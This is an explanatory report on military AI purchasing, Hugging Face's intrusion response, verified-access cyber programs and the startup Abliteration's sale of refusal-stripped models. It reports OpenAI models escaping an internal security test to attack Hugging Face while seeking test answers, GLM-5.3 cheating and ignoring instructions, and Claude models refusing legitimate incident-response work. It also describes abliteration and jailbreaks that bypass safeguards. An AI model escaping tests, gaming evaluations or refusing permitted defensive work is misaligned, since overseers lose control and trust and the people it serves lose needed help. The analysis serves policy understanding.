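| Law | Section 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
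| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Lin found little evidence of danger. The only justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the government had kept discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Those talks and Michael's email of March 4 are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

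The D.C. Circuit appeals court gave the Pentagon's fears more weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Katsas concluded that the Pentagon reasonably feared further manipulation of Claude's design.

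The refusals that the government cited most often in Lin's court came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that this version refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas's concern still makes sense for future models, because even a model that cannot change after delivery can arrive with new restrictions trained into it, and the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

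This reasoning applies equally well to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, and its commercial GPT 5.2 refused far more of EdgeRunner's military prompts than Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. The Pentagon can reasonably prefer a supplier that accepts its contract terms, but that preference is weak evidence that Anthropic is a saboteur.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for using a dictionary to settle key parts of the case when Congress's own statements describe different threats. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. The case was still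 open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's Pentagon business. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers, and Hegseth's January order still requires a clause that Anthropic will not sign. Some contractors may also leave. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

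### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's main concerns. Chief executive Sam Altman said when he announced the deal that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI said the contract allows all lawful purposes and ties these limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater".

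OpenAI's most concrete limit is its cloud-only rule. OpenAI presented it as a safeguard against use in weapons, while Defense One treated it as a shortcoming, and both descriptions are fair.

But the limit depends on where the model runs, and a model at headquarters can do a great deal of harm without being installed in a weapon. From the cloud, it could recommend targets to an officer who approves them too quickly, or analyze data about Americans for surveillance. OpenAI must rely on its contract and monitoring to prevent such uses.

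The limit also does not prevent anyone else from putting AI into weapons. The military can buy battlefield models from other firms, which have no reason to adopt a restriction that would exclude them from their own market.

### What the startups sell

Smack Technologies, the startup that trains its own military models, visibly benefited from Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Its main product, Omega, helps Marines decide which targets to strike and with what. A plan for a large strike has to coordinate aircraft, sensors and munitions from many places, and some tasks must happen a set number of seconds before others. If one aircraft drops out, the rest of the plan may fail. The company says Omega can generate options in minutes and repair a disrupted plan in seconds.

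Smack trains its models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and learns from a score for each result. Its chief executive, Andrew Markoff, argues that people with military experience have to help design this training because military manuals do not contain everything a planner knows. He also told Defense One that there is no training set for World War Three. The risk is that a model trained this way learns whatever its designers choose to score, and a war may not follow their assumptions.

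The timing of Smack Technologies' funding helps separate the effects of Anthropic's refusal from demand that already existed. Smack announced its first $32 million on March 2, the Monday after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. Investors must have committed that money earlier, so the ban cannot explain it. The ban may help explain the next round, $61 million in August. Stone reported for Reuters that the ban led the military branches to look for more AI suppliers. The Marine Corps and Navy held talks with Smack in the spring and pressed it to speed up production.

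Actual sales are smaller, or at least less clear. In July Smack announced two contracts to build prototypes, one with the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and one with the Joint Fires Network. It said only that together they were worth "more than seven figures", which could mean anything from a little over $1 million to more than $10 million. Smack seems to be preparing for large orders rather than filling them. It grew from 19 employees in April to 51 in August, and it is developing a display that troops wear on the forearm, with 10 to 20 prototypes planned.

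webAI sells models that customers run on their own equipment. Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer who heads its public-sector business, told Defense One that military buyers want "control over the model, the data, and the infrastructure it runs on." They would use such systems for logistics, equipment maintenance and intelligence analysis, among other things. Defense One mentions no military contract for webAI, so Rathje's remarks are better evidence of what the company hopes to sell than of what the military has bought.

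Ask Sage, by contrast, is an intermediary that gives government users access to many developers' models through one secure service. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, is a former chief software officer of the Air Force. If the Pentagon bans one developer, users can switch to another model without learning a new system. This convenience was valuable even before the dispute became public. In November 2025, BigBear.ai, a defense software company, announced that it would buy Ask Sage for $250 million. But an intermediary cannot supply Claude for Pentagon work while the ban lasts, and the other models still have the refusals that their developers trained into them.

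### Demand that did not come from refusals

The only demand that Anthropic's refusal directly created was for a general model that the Pentagon could use on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI was the first to benefit. A startup with 51 employees was unlikely to replace Claude across the military, and the early deployments of military-tuned models that Vincent reported suggest that much of the displaced work stayed with large developers.

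Anthropic's refusal also made the Pentagon want more suppliers. That helped Smack and should help Ask Sage, even if neither offers anything Anthropic prohibited. An officer might buy Omega just to avoid depending on one company again.

The military would have other needs even if Anthropic had signed. Many troops, like EdgeRunner's customers, need models that work offline. Relying on data centers is also risky, since Iran has already targeted one of Amazon's in Bahrain. Planners want software that can calculate distances and timings. Markoff said in March that models like Claude could not do this well enough, but general models have improved quickly since then. A fair test would compare Omega with current models on the same plans.

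Buyers may even want a model that challenges them more. Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander at the defense firm IntelliGenesis, told Defense One that large developers' models often tell users what they want to hear. The firm is working on a method that makes a model question the user's assumptions, for instance by asking what would happen if a supposed cause were absent. A planner with a bad idea may need such questions more than a model that never refuses.

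The Army is trying to meet some of these needs itself. As the dispute reached its peak, it announced Project Aria, an effort to develop and deploy AI for soldiers' operational problems. The startups may therefore have to compete with their best customer.

### Testing, approval and legal review

Markoff has said that the people who deploy Smack's technology are responsible for how it is used. There is a good argument for this, since officers are bound by the law of war and can be punished for breaking it. But an officer cannot judge a plan well without knowing how often the software makes mistakes, and Smack is in the best position to measure that.

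Stone's report and Defense One's describe what Omega should do and how fast, but they give no error rates, mention no legal review, and don't explain who must approve a plan before troops act on it. In Smack Technologies' *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B*, Markoff says that humans belong in the process "where they are ethically and strategically valuable" and should be removed elsewhere. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify which decisions Smack would hand to software.

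The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires realistic testing and legal review. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them.

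The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although people often assume it does. It binds the military rather than its suppliers, so a startup has to follow it only as far as its contract and the military's reviewers require. Planning software probably doesn't need the special approval if an officer chooses the target and orders the strike. If the military connected the same software to a weapon that attacked without further approval, the rules for autonomous weapons would apply.

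The military tests the general models it buys. According to Lin's ruling, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They gave it prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and with earlier results. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Similar independent testing by the military would make Smack's and webAI's claims more convincing, but there is no public account of such an evaluation for either company.

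Testing each model separately would not be enough for Ask Sage, because users can switch models in the middle of a task. A prompt that works safely with one model may produce a bad answer from the next. The military would need to test the combinations of model and task that its people use, and there is no public record of how much of this testing it does.

If Smack's Omega repairs a strike plan in seconds, an officer will need far longer than that to check the new targets properly. In a fast battle, officers will face pressure to skip the check. If they do, their approval will add little protection for anyone near the target.

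## Hugging Face's refused requests and verified access for security work

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, found an intruder in its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to work out quickly what the intruder had done. Anthropic's models refused much of the work, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have since expanded their verified-access programs for security professionals. Either program would probably have covered Hugging Face's request, but only if the company had joined before the attack.

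### The log that Claude would not analyze

From July 9 to July 13, an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal security test, and that they were looking for the test's answers.

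According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They wanted AI agents to read all of it, put the events in order, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This required sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

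Hugging Face did not name the models at first. In a longer report on July 27, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). That wording suggests the models did some of it.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept the log, which referred to stolen credentials, inside the company. Using a hosted model would have meant sending the log outside, even if the model had refused no requests.

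The models that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had deliberately reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in public products because it wanted to measure the most they could do. They therefore had fewer restrictions than the models Hugging Face first tried to use for its defense. Hugging Face did not know what had attacked it when it published its account. It supposed that someone had either tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its own verified access program.

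### Why defense looks like attack

Suppose a small online shop logs every request to its website. One line of the log contains code that a visitor typed into the search box, hoping the shop's server would run it. The shop's technician pastes the line into a chatbot and asks what the code does and whether it worked.

The visitor could paste in the same line and ask the same question to find out why the attack failed. The two requests differ in who is asking and who owns the website, and a filter that examines only the text cannot determine either. Adding "this is my server" would not set the technician's request apart, because the visitor could write that too.

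A filter could allow explanations of malicious code and block requests to improve it. That would help the shop, though an explanation of why an attack failed may give the attacker most of what they need to fix the attack. Long logs also make false alarms more likely. If a filter wrongly flagged one event in a thousand, it would flag about 17 events in a log the size of Hugging Face's.

Anthropic keeps a wide safety margin because of this ambiguity. Its generally available models block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

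### What one incident can show

Hugging Face's request was clearly legitimate, since it was the victim of a break-in and wanted to examine the evidence on its own computers. Ng's team had also met refusals when it checked its own software, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models.

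We can't infer from this incident how often this happens, or how much it harms a more typical company. Hugging Face's business is hosting models like GLM-5.2, so it had the hardware and staff to run one at short notice. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need more than 375 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. A law firm in the same position would probably have had to hire a security company.

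Like Ng's team, Hugging Face met its lawful need with a free download, so the incident is also weak evidence that a market for specialist vendors exists.

Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argued that responders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged. Delangue had an interest in the lesson he drew from the incident, since his company depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

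Sacks is right about the log, because blocking its analysis protected nobody when any attacker could download GLM-5.2. His argument is weaker for tasks that hosted models do much better than open ones, because a filter on those tasks withholds help that attackers cannot easily get elsewhere.

Hugging Face drew the more modest conclusion that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised defenders to test a capable local model before they need it. That is good advice for any company that can afford the hardware, whatever the large developers do about refusals.

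### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Verified access gives the developer facts missing from the text of a request. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. The newsletter called the block "the right call" because Anthropic did not yet know who was asking.

Anthropic's program had one level of access at the time of the Hugging Face incident and has had three since October 6. OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has had two since August.

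| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant to allow | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | None set |
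| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None given |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | None given |

For Defense Access, Anthropic checks an individual's government identity document and may ask for a live selfie. An organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they will need phishing-resistant authentication, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys.

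Red Team Access also requires the organization to attest to background checks, control over its staff's devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and to prove that it does this kind of work. An in-house team, for example, can show professional certifications or a redacted test report, and must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access.

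Approval at any tier also gives access to Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher with Defense Access can use it. In April, only about 40 organizations had access to Mythos. Anthropic now mostly restricts what each user can do with the model rather than who can use it. Anthropic says members of Project Glasswing, the program behind the April release, move into the Specialized tier without a new review.

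Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference in every tier, and warns that its filters may still block some permitted work. It normally keeps records of approved users' requests to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. It plans to let eligible organizations store these records in cloud systems they control. That might reassure a company in Hugging Face's position, but it would still have to send its log to a hosted model.

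Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many people apply or how many it rejects, though Anthropic has said that high demand is slowing its Red Team reviews. Even the two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for a company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday and has not yet applied.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI asks applicants about their organization, security skills and intended work, and checks a government ID. Approval may change less than an applicant expects, as OpenAI's test results show. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack, that each version completed.

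| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not the refusals the model learned in training. The model itself refused nearly all of these requests, so removing the filters made little difference. OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to get past the learned refusals.

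OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the requests in them resembled attacks far more than Hugging Face's log analysis did. The 2.0% figure is therefore weak evidence of how Daybreak Blue would handle a defender's ordinary work. In a test of finding and reporting flaws in code, the specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

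According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue users get its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with standard safeguards, and only Daybreak Red loosens them. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so an independent researcher can get Anthropic's top model with looser safeguards but generally not OpenAI's. Even organizations with Red access need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialized model.

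The looser safeguards take effect only after approved users switch them on, which limits accidental use. OpenAI monitors the accounts, and since September 1 it has required individual participants to log in with a hardware security key. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the extra checks will not prevent every misuse.

### The same problem in biology

Biologists face a similar difficulty, because a vaccine developer and someone who wants to cause an outbreak may both ask how a virus infects cells. Anthropic initially put a very broad biology filter on Fable 5 because, it said, building a more precise one first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. As a result, many legitimate researchers needed an exemption.

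Anthropic handles biology requests through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology filters, so a company that does both has to apply for each. Before this, Anthropic made exceptions by hand. It wrote in an earlier account of its safeguards that its staff let some users work without the filters after checking whether their organization was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information.

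OpenAI has two levels of access in biology, both for organizations. Through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organizations can apply to use OpenAI's general models for legitimate research by giving details about themselves and their planned uses. For more demanding work, OpenAI released a specialist model, GPT‑Rosalind, as a limited preview in April. A September update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced that eligible organizations worldwide could apply for it.

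Through a program called Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI also sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers who build tools to prepare for biological threats. Public health agencies could then benefit from the model by using those developers' tools.

### Can a verified company work for its clients?

A security company needs separate approval from Anthropic for each service or product involved in client work. Anthropic aims to decide on each one in about a week. A company that serves clients without this approval can lose its access altogether.

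Clients do not need to be verified if the vendor doesn't give them access to the model. In Anthropic's application, the vendor must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a company officer must sign off on it. Once approved, a security firm could use Claude to analyze a hacked client's logs, then check the findings and send the client a report.

A client that wants to prompt the model needs its own approval. Some coding tools and other products built on Claude let customers link their accounts to Anthropic and apply for Defense or Red Team Access themselves. This is slower for the customer, but it means Anthropic loosens its safeguards only for customers it has checked.

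OpenAI's rules are less clear for consultants. OpenAI lets approved staff test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization, which seems to cover a consultant working on a client's network. But it also says Daybreak is for internal use only and bans its use in customer-facing work. It would be safer for a consultancy to get a written answer from OpenAI before relying on the first rule.

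Under participant terms in use in August 2026, a company that breaks the rules must cover OpenAI for claims by third parties, and the usual limits on the company's liability do not apply. The terms also forbid sharing or selling access without OpenAI's written consent.

OpenAI has a separate partner program for vendors that want to put these capabilities into their products. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives Cisco and Cloudflare as examples of the companies the program is for. Consulting firms can also apply, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. The program is an exception to Daybreak's ordinary terms, which forbid participants to embed their access in products.

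Even internal access can help a vendor's customers. Reclaim Security, which fixes weaknesses in its customers' systems, uses Claude to research how attacks work. Its chief executive, Barak Klinghofer, says in the company's announcement that the model "never runs the fix". Elisity, another security vendor, says that Anthropic limited its access to the uses Elisity had declared.

Both companies publicized their admission, as NopSec did, and customers may read it as a seal of quality. Anthropic checks who a company is, what work it does and how it protects its access, but it does not test the quality of the company's product.

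### Do the programs favor large firms?

Delangue told Forlini that defenders everywhere need powerful tools, "not just the biggest companies". The early membership lists support his complaint. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* names Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi and Cisco among the participants. OpenAI's criteria include how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which must help a company like Cisco more than a local consultancy.

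There is a case for starting with large organizations, since a flaw in a major bank or a maker of network equipment affects many people. A public record is also useful evidence, because an attacker can register a company in a day but can't easily fake years of published research. AppSec Santa concluded from the early approvals that Anthropic was looking for this kind of record, tied to a particular organization.

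Under Anthropic's current rules, a firm's record matters more than its size. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one recent credit in the public catalog of software flaws, which a two-person firm could earn. Small firms without such a credit can instead qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with recognized certifications, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year.

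These rules address much of the criticism, but they still exclude some capable people. A new firm cannot use the small-firm route in its first year, and an independent tester cannot apply for the offensive tiers at either developer. Background checks and managed devices also cost a small firm a larger share of its revenue than they cost a bank.

Anthropic considers whether the laws where an organization operates could force it to hand over its access. That concern is sensible, but it means an honest security team may be refused because of its government, however good its evidence is.

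Anthropic also offers help that does not require passing these checks. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) launched free, regular security scans for open-source projects and a program that sends engineers to organizations protecting infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. It acknowledged that these defenders are severely short of resources. The scans may find flaws before an attacker does, but they would not help a small business learn what an intruder has already done.

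Most such businesses have no security staff to verify. They buy protection from a vendor, so the rules on client work will affect them more than the rules on who can get an account.

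## Abliteration and the sale of models that do not refuse

An independent security tester cannot apply for the offensive tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, will sell that tester a model that almost never refuses, on plans that start at $10 a month. By default, the company keeps no record of what customers ask. It also sells a way to add safety rules, but each customer decides whether to buy it and what the rules should be.

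### The company and its customers

Abliteration, whose legal name is Social Keyboard, Inc., takes open-weight models made by other companies, removes most of their refusals and sells access to the altered models. Its name is also the general word for altering a model this way. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company launched a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on August 31, 2026. Hugging Face had used the previous GLM model to investigate a break-in of its own systems.

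Abliteration offers its version only as a hosted model that customers cannot download, as famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains. The company could therefore monitor its customers and cut them off, a power that Z.ai gave up when it released GLM-5.3 for download.

Gizmodo links the product to complaints that Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic had narrowed the biology filter by the time Abliteration's model appeared, but security professionals were still complaining.

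In *AI refusal alternative for legitimate security, defense, and safety work*, Abliteration argues that large developers often refuse a request because of its topic, without considering who is asking or why. It names four kinds of customers:

| Customer | What large developers often refuse, according to Abliteration |
|---|---|
| Content-moderation teams | Examples of harassment, scams and other abuse |
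| Security testers | Attack code and malware analysis for authorized tests |
| Defense and government teams | Threat and mission scenarios for training |
| AI safety researchers | Prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards |

All four can have lawful reasons to ask. A platform that wants software to spot scam messages has to train it on many examples, and a model can write them without exposing real victims' private messages. Abliteration says that generating such training data is its most valuable use. It has also reported strong early demand for testing whether someone can trick the AI agents of banks and other large companies into doing something unauthorized.

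The company names no customers and gives no sales figures to support this. One of its web pages, *LLM guardrails vs policy gateway*, still contains a note about common American search phrases and the readers the page is meant to attract. The four groups are better evidence of whom Abliteration hopes to sell to than of who pays. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says some security firms find these models useful for advanced attack tests, while others prefer to fine-tune an existing model themselves.

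On October 23 Abliteration launched a cheaper model, built on one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It accepts images as well as text, and the company offered it to "product owners and defenders". Wright (2026) criticizes the timing in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites, and site owners were still rushing to install the fixes. A cheap model that would help with security work was as useful to anyone hoping to attack those sites before they were fixed as it was to their owners.

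### How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos

A model that never refuses is of little use if it cannot do the work, and GLM-5.3 can do much of it. Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities, and it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai was worried enough to delay the download for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and let selected security partners try the model.

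Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model from April, on two tests of their ability to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
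| Exploits that take full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

Both differences are small enough that chance could explain them. Both models also failed at most of what they tried, but GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the second test. In a separate trial, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision from an Anthropic researcher. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

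A downloadable model took about five months to come this close to one that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, which matches the usual delay. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A security tester who buys from Abliteration therefore gets roughly what Anthropic's partners had last spring. That is plenty for many jobs, though a tester with verified access to Mythos 5.2 would have a stronger model.

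Removing a model's refusals seems to do little harm to its abilities. According to Wright (2026), in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, Anthropic's researchers made their own abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 and gave it three public tests of whether a model turns down dangerous requests. The original scored about 90% on each test, and the copy scored 3%, 2% and 12%. The researchers found no significant loss of ability. The startup Abliteration's product may differ from Anthropic's copy, and the benchmark scores the company advertises are self-reported.

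Testers also need a model that follows instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but sometimes violated its instructions. A tester has permission to attack only particular systems. If the model ignores that limit, the tester may break into a stranger's network, and removing refusals would not make this less likely.

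### Safety rules written by the customer

Abliteration responds to safety concerns with a product called Policy Gateway, which sits between the customer's software and the model and checks each request and reply against rules the customer has written. Depending on the rules, it can allow, refuse or rewrite a request, remove personal details from it, or send it to a person for review.

The company's homepage, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, gives three examples of how this might work. The layer allows a security team's request for attack code for a known flaw. It removes a patient's details from a question about their chest pain before the question is answered. It blocks a request for help publishing a Twitter user's private information.

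The best argument for this arrangement is that customers know things a developer does not. A testing firm knows which of its staff have a contract to attack which system, and a filter cannot determine this from the text of a request. Abliteration makes a version of this argument in *Azure AI Content Safety vs Policy Gateway*. It contrasts its product with Microsoft's filters, which it says customers cannot remove.

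Customers and developers have different reasons for making a model refuse. A developer's filter against attack code protects potential victims of hacking, who are not party to the customer's contract. Left to write their own rules, criminals would not write any, and companies will mainly protect themselves, for example from employees who leak data or a chatbot that insults their clients.

The rules are also cruder than the homepage examples suggest. According to Abliteration's documentation for *Policy Gateway*, they mainly check for listed words and for broad categories, such as harassment, taken from OpenAI's moderation system. If a customer lists permitted terms, the layer refuses every message that contains none of them. A sample policy for security teams permits four phrases, including "penetration testing". A customer who copied this rule would again get refusals that depend on wording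 rather than purpose. The rule would refuse a tester who wrote "pentest", but an employee with no authorization could satisfy it by typing the full phrase.

Abliteration states in *What is abliteration* that the governance layer is "opt-in," and the model underneath is unrestricted. In April the layer cost at least $300 a month, thirty times the price of the cheapest plan for the model. Customers who pay for it can run it in a mode that records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. They can also set it to temporarily stop enforcing a policy if refusals suddenly rise. This protects a business from a badly written rule, but a burst of harmful requests would also switch off the rule.

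The log has a similar weakness. It records each decision, the reason for it and a tag for the user, but not the text of prompts and replies, according to *Policy Gateway Security & Privacy*. If a client accused a testing firm of attacking a system outside the agreed scope, the firm could show that its policy allowed an employee's request at a certain time. It could not show what the employee asked for unless it had kept the text itself. The standard package keeps the log for 30 days, and a dispute could easily start after that.

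### Two fixed limits and few checks

Abliteration does impose some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not write text depicting child sexual abuse or self-harm and cannot produce images or video. The restriction on self-harm text excludes some of the customers the company is courting, since a moderation team that wants to detect posts about self-harm needs examples of them.

These limits do not cover some of the most dangerous requests. Wright recounts that TechCrunch found Abliteration's AI would write code to steal passwords saved in Chrome and would help with growing a dangerous pathogen. A company that can block writing about self-harm could presumably try to block help with pathogens too, without much hindering the security testers it wants to serve. SC Media reports that the company is working on preventing violence.

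The company has no standard identity check. It told famesystems that such checks are poor at separating legitimate from abusive use, and that barriers to access could exclude smaller providers. The first point is partly right, because a criminal can pass an identity check, sometimes with somebody else's documents. But checks also discourage people who don't want their name attached to a request, and they give investigators a lead. The second point is weaker, since even a one-person firm can complete the identity check for Anthropic's Defense Access tier.

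According to *LLMs for Security Teams*, Abliteration limits security customers to authorized testing and research, requires them to have written permission for any system they target, and warns that it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts. It probably could not investigate much, though. *Data Handling at abliteration.ai* says that by default the company stores token counts (a measure of how much text a customer used), times, error codes and billing records. If the police traced an attack to an account, Abliteration could use these records to tell them who had paid and when the account was busy, but not what the customer had asked the model to do.

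Customers have good reason not to want their prompts stored, since a tester's prompts may describe a client's unrepaired flaws and someone could steal the stored copy. But Abliteration could let customers keep the records in their own cloud systems, as Anthropic plans to do, without reintroducing refusals. Records also help a company detect misuse. Wright notes that Anthropic reported in September that it had detected several attempts over eight months to use Claude to develop weapons, including biological ones. Without records, Abliteration would struggle to produce such a report about its own customers.

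### The dispute over selling unrestricted models

Abliteration's co-founder, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, says defenders need to imitate attackers so that they can "move as fast as possible". Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai had similarly argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers. The argument is persuasive in the case of people whom verified access leaves out.

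Defenders of such firms can also point out that the product is available elsewhere, so an attacker whom Abliteration turned away would have other options. WYSU (2026) reported in May that removing an open model's safeguards had become much easier and more popular in recent months. Vonk puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on its tests, found that simple techniques got past the unaltered model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

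Those options take more effort, however. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Like GLM-5.2, it is too large for most people to run on a computer they own. Abliteration supplies both the hardware and the altered model. That makes little difference to a well-equipped criminal group but could matter a great deal to someone with bad intentions and an ordinary laptop.

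Several critics have objected to the sale of abliterated models. Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation" and that US technology was helping to develop and run the models. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and AI podcast host, predicted a gray market in altered copies of other companies' models. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm.

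McGuire's criticism is the most useful of these because it concerns the company rather than the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT license, which lets others alter and sell it, so neither Z.ai nor the US government can easily recall the copies already circulating. A Palo Alto company that rents out one of those copies is much easier to regulate. When McGuire commented, no federal rule required developers to build particular safeguards into a model, and the government's voluntary checks exempted open models.

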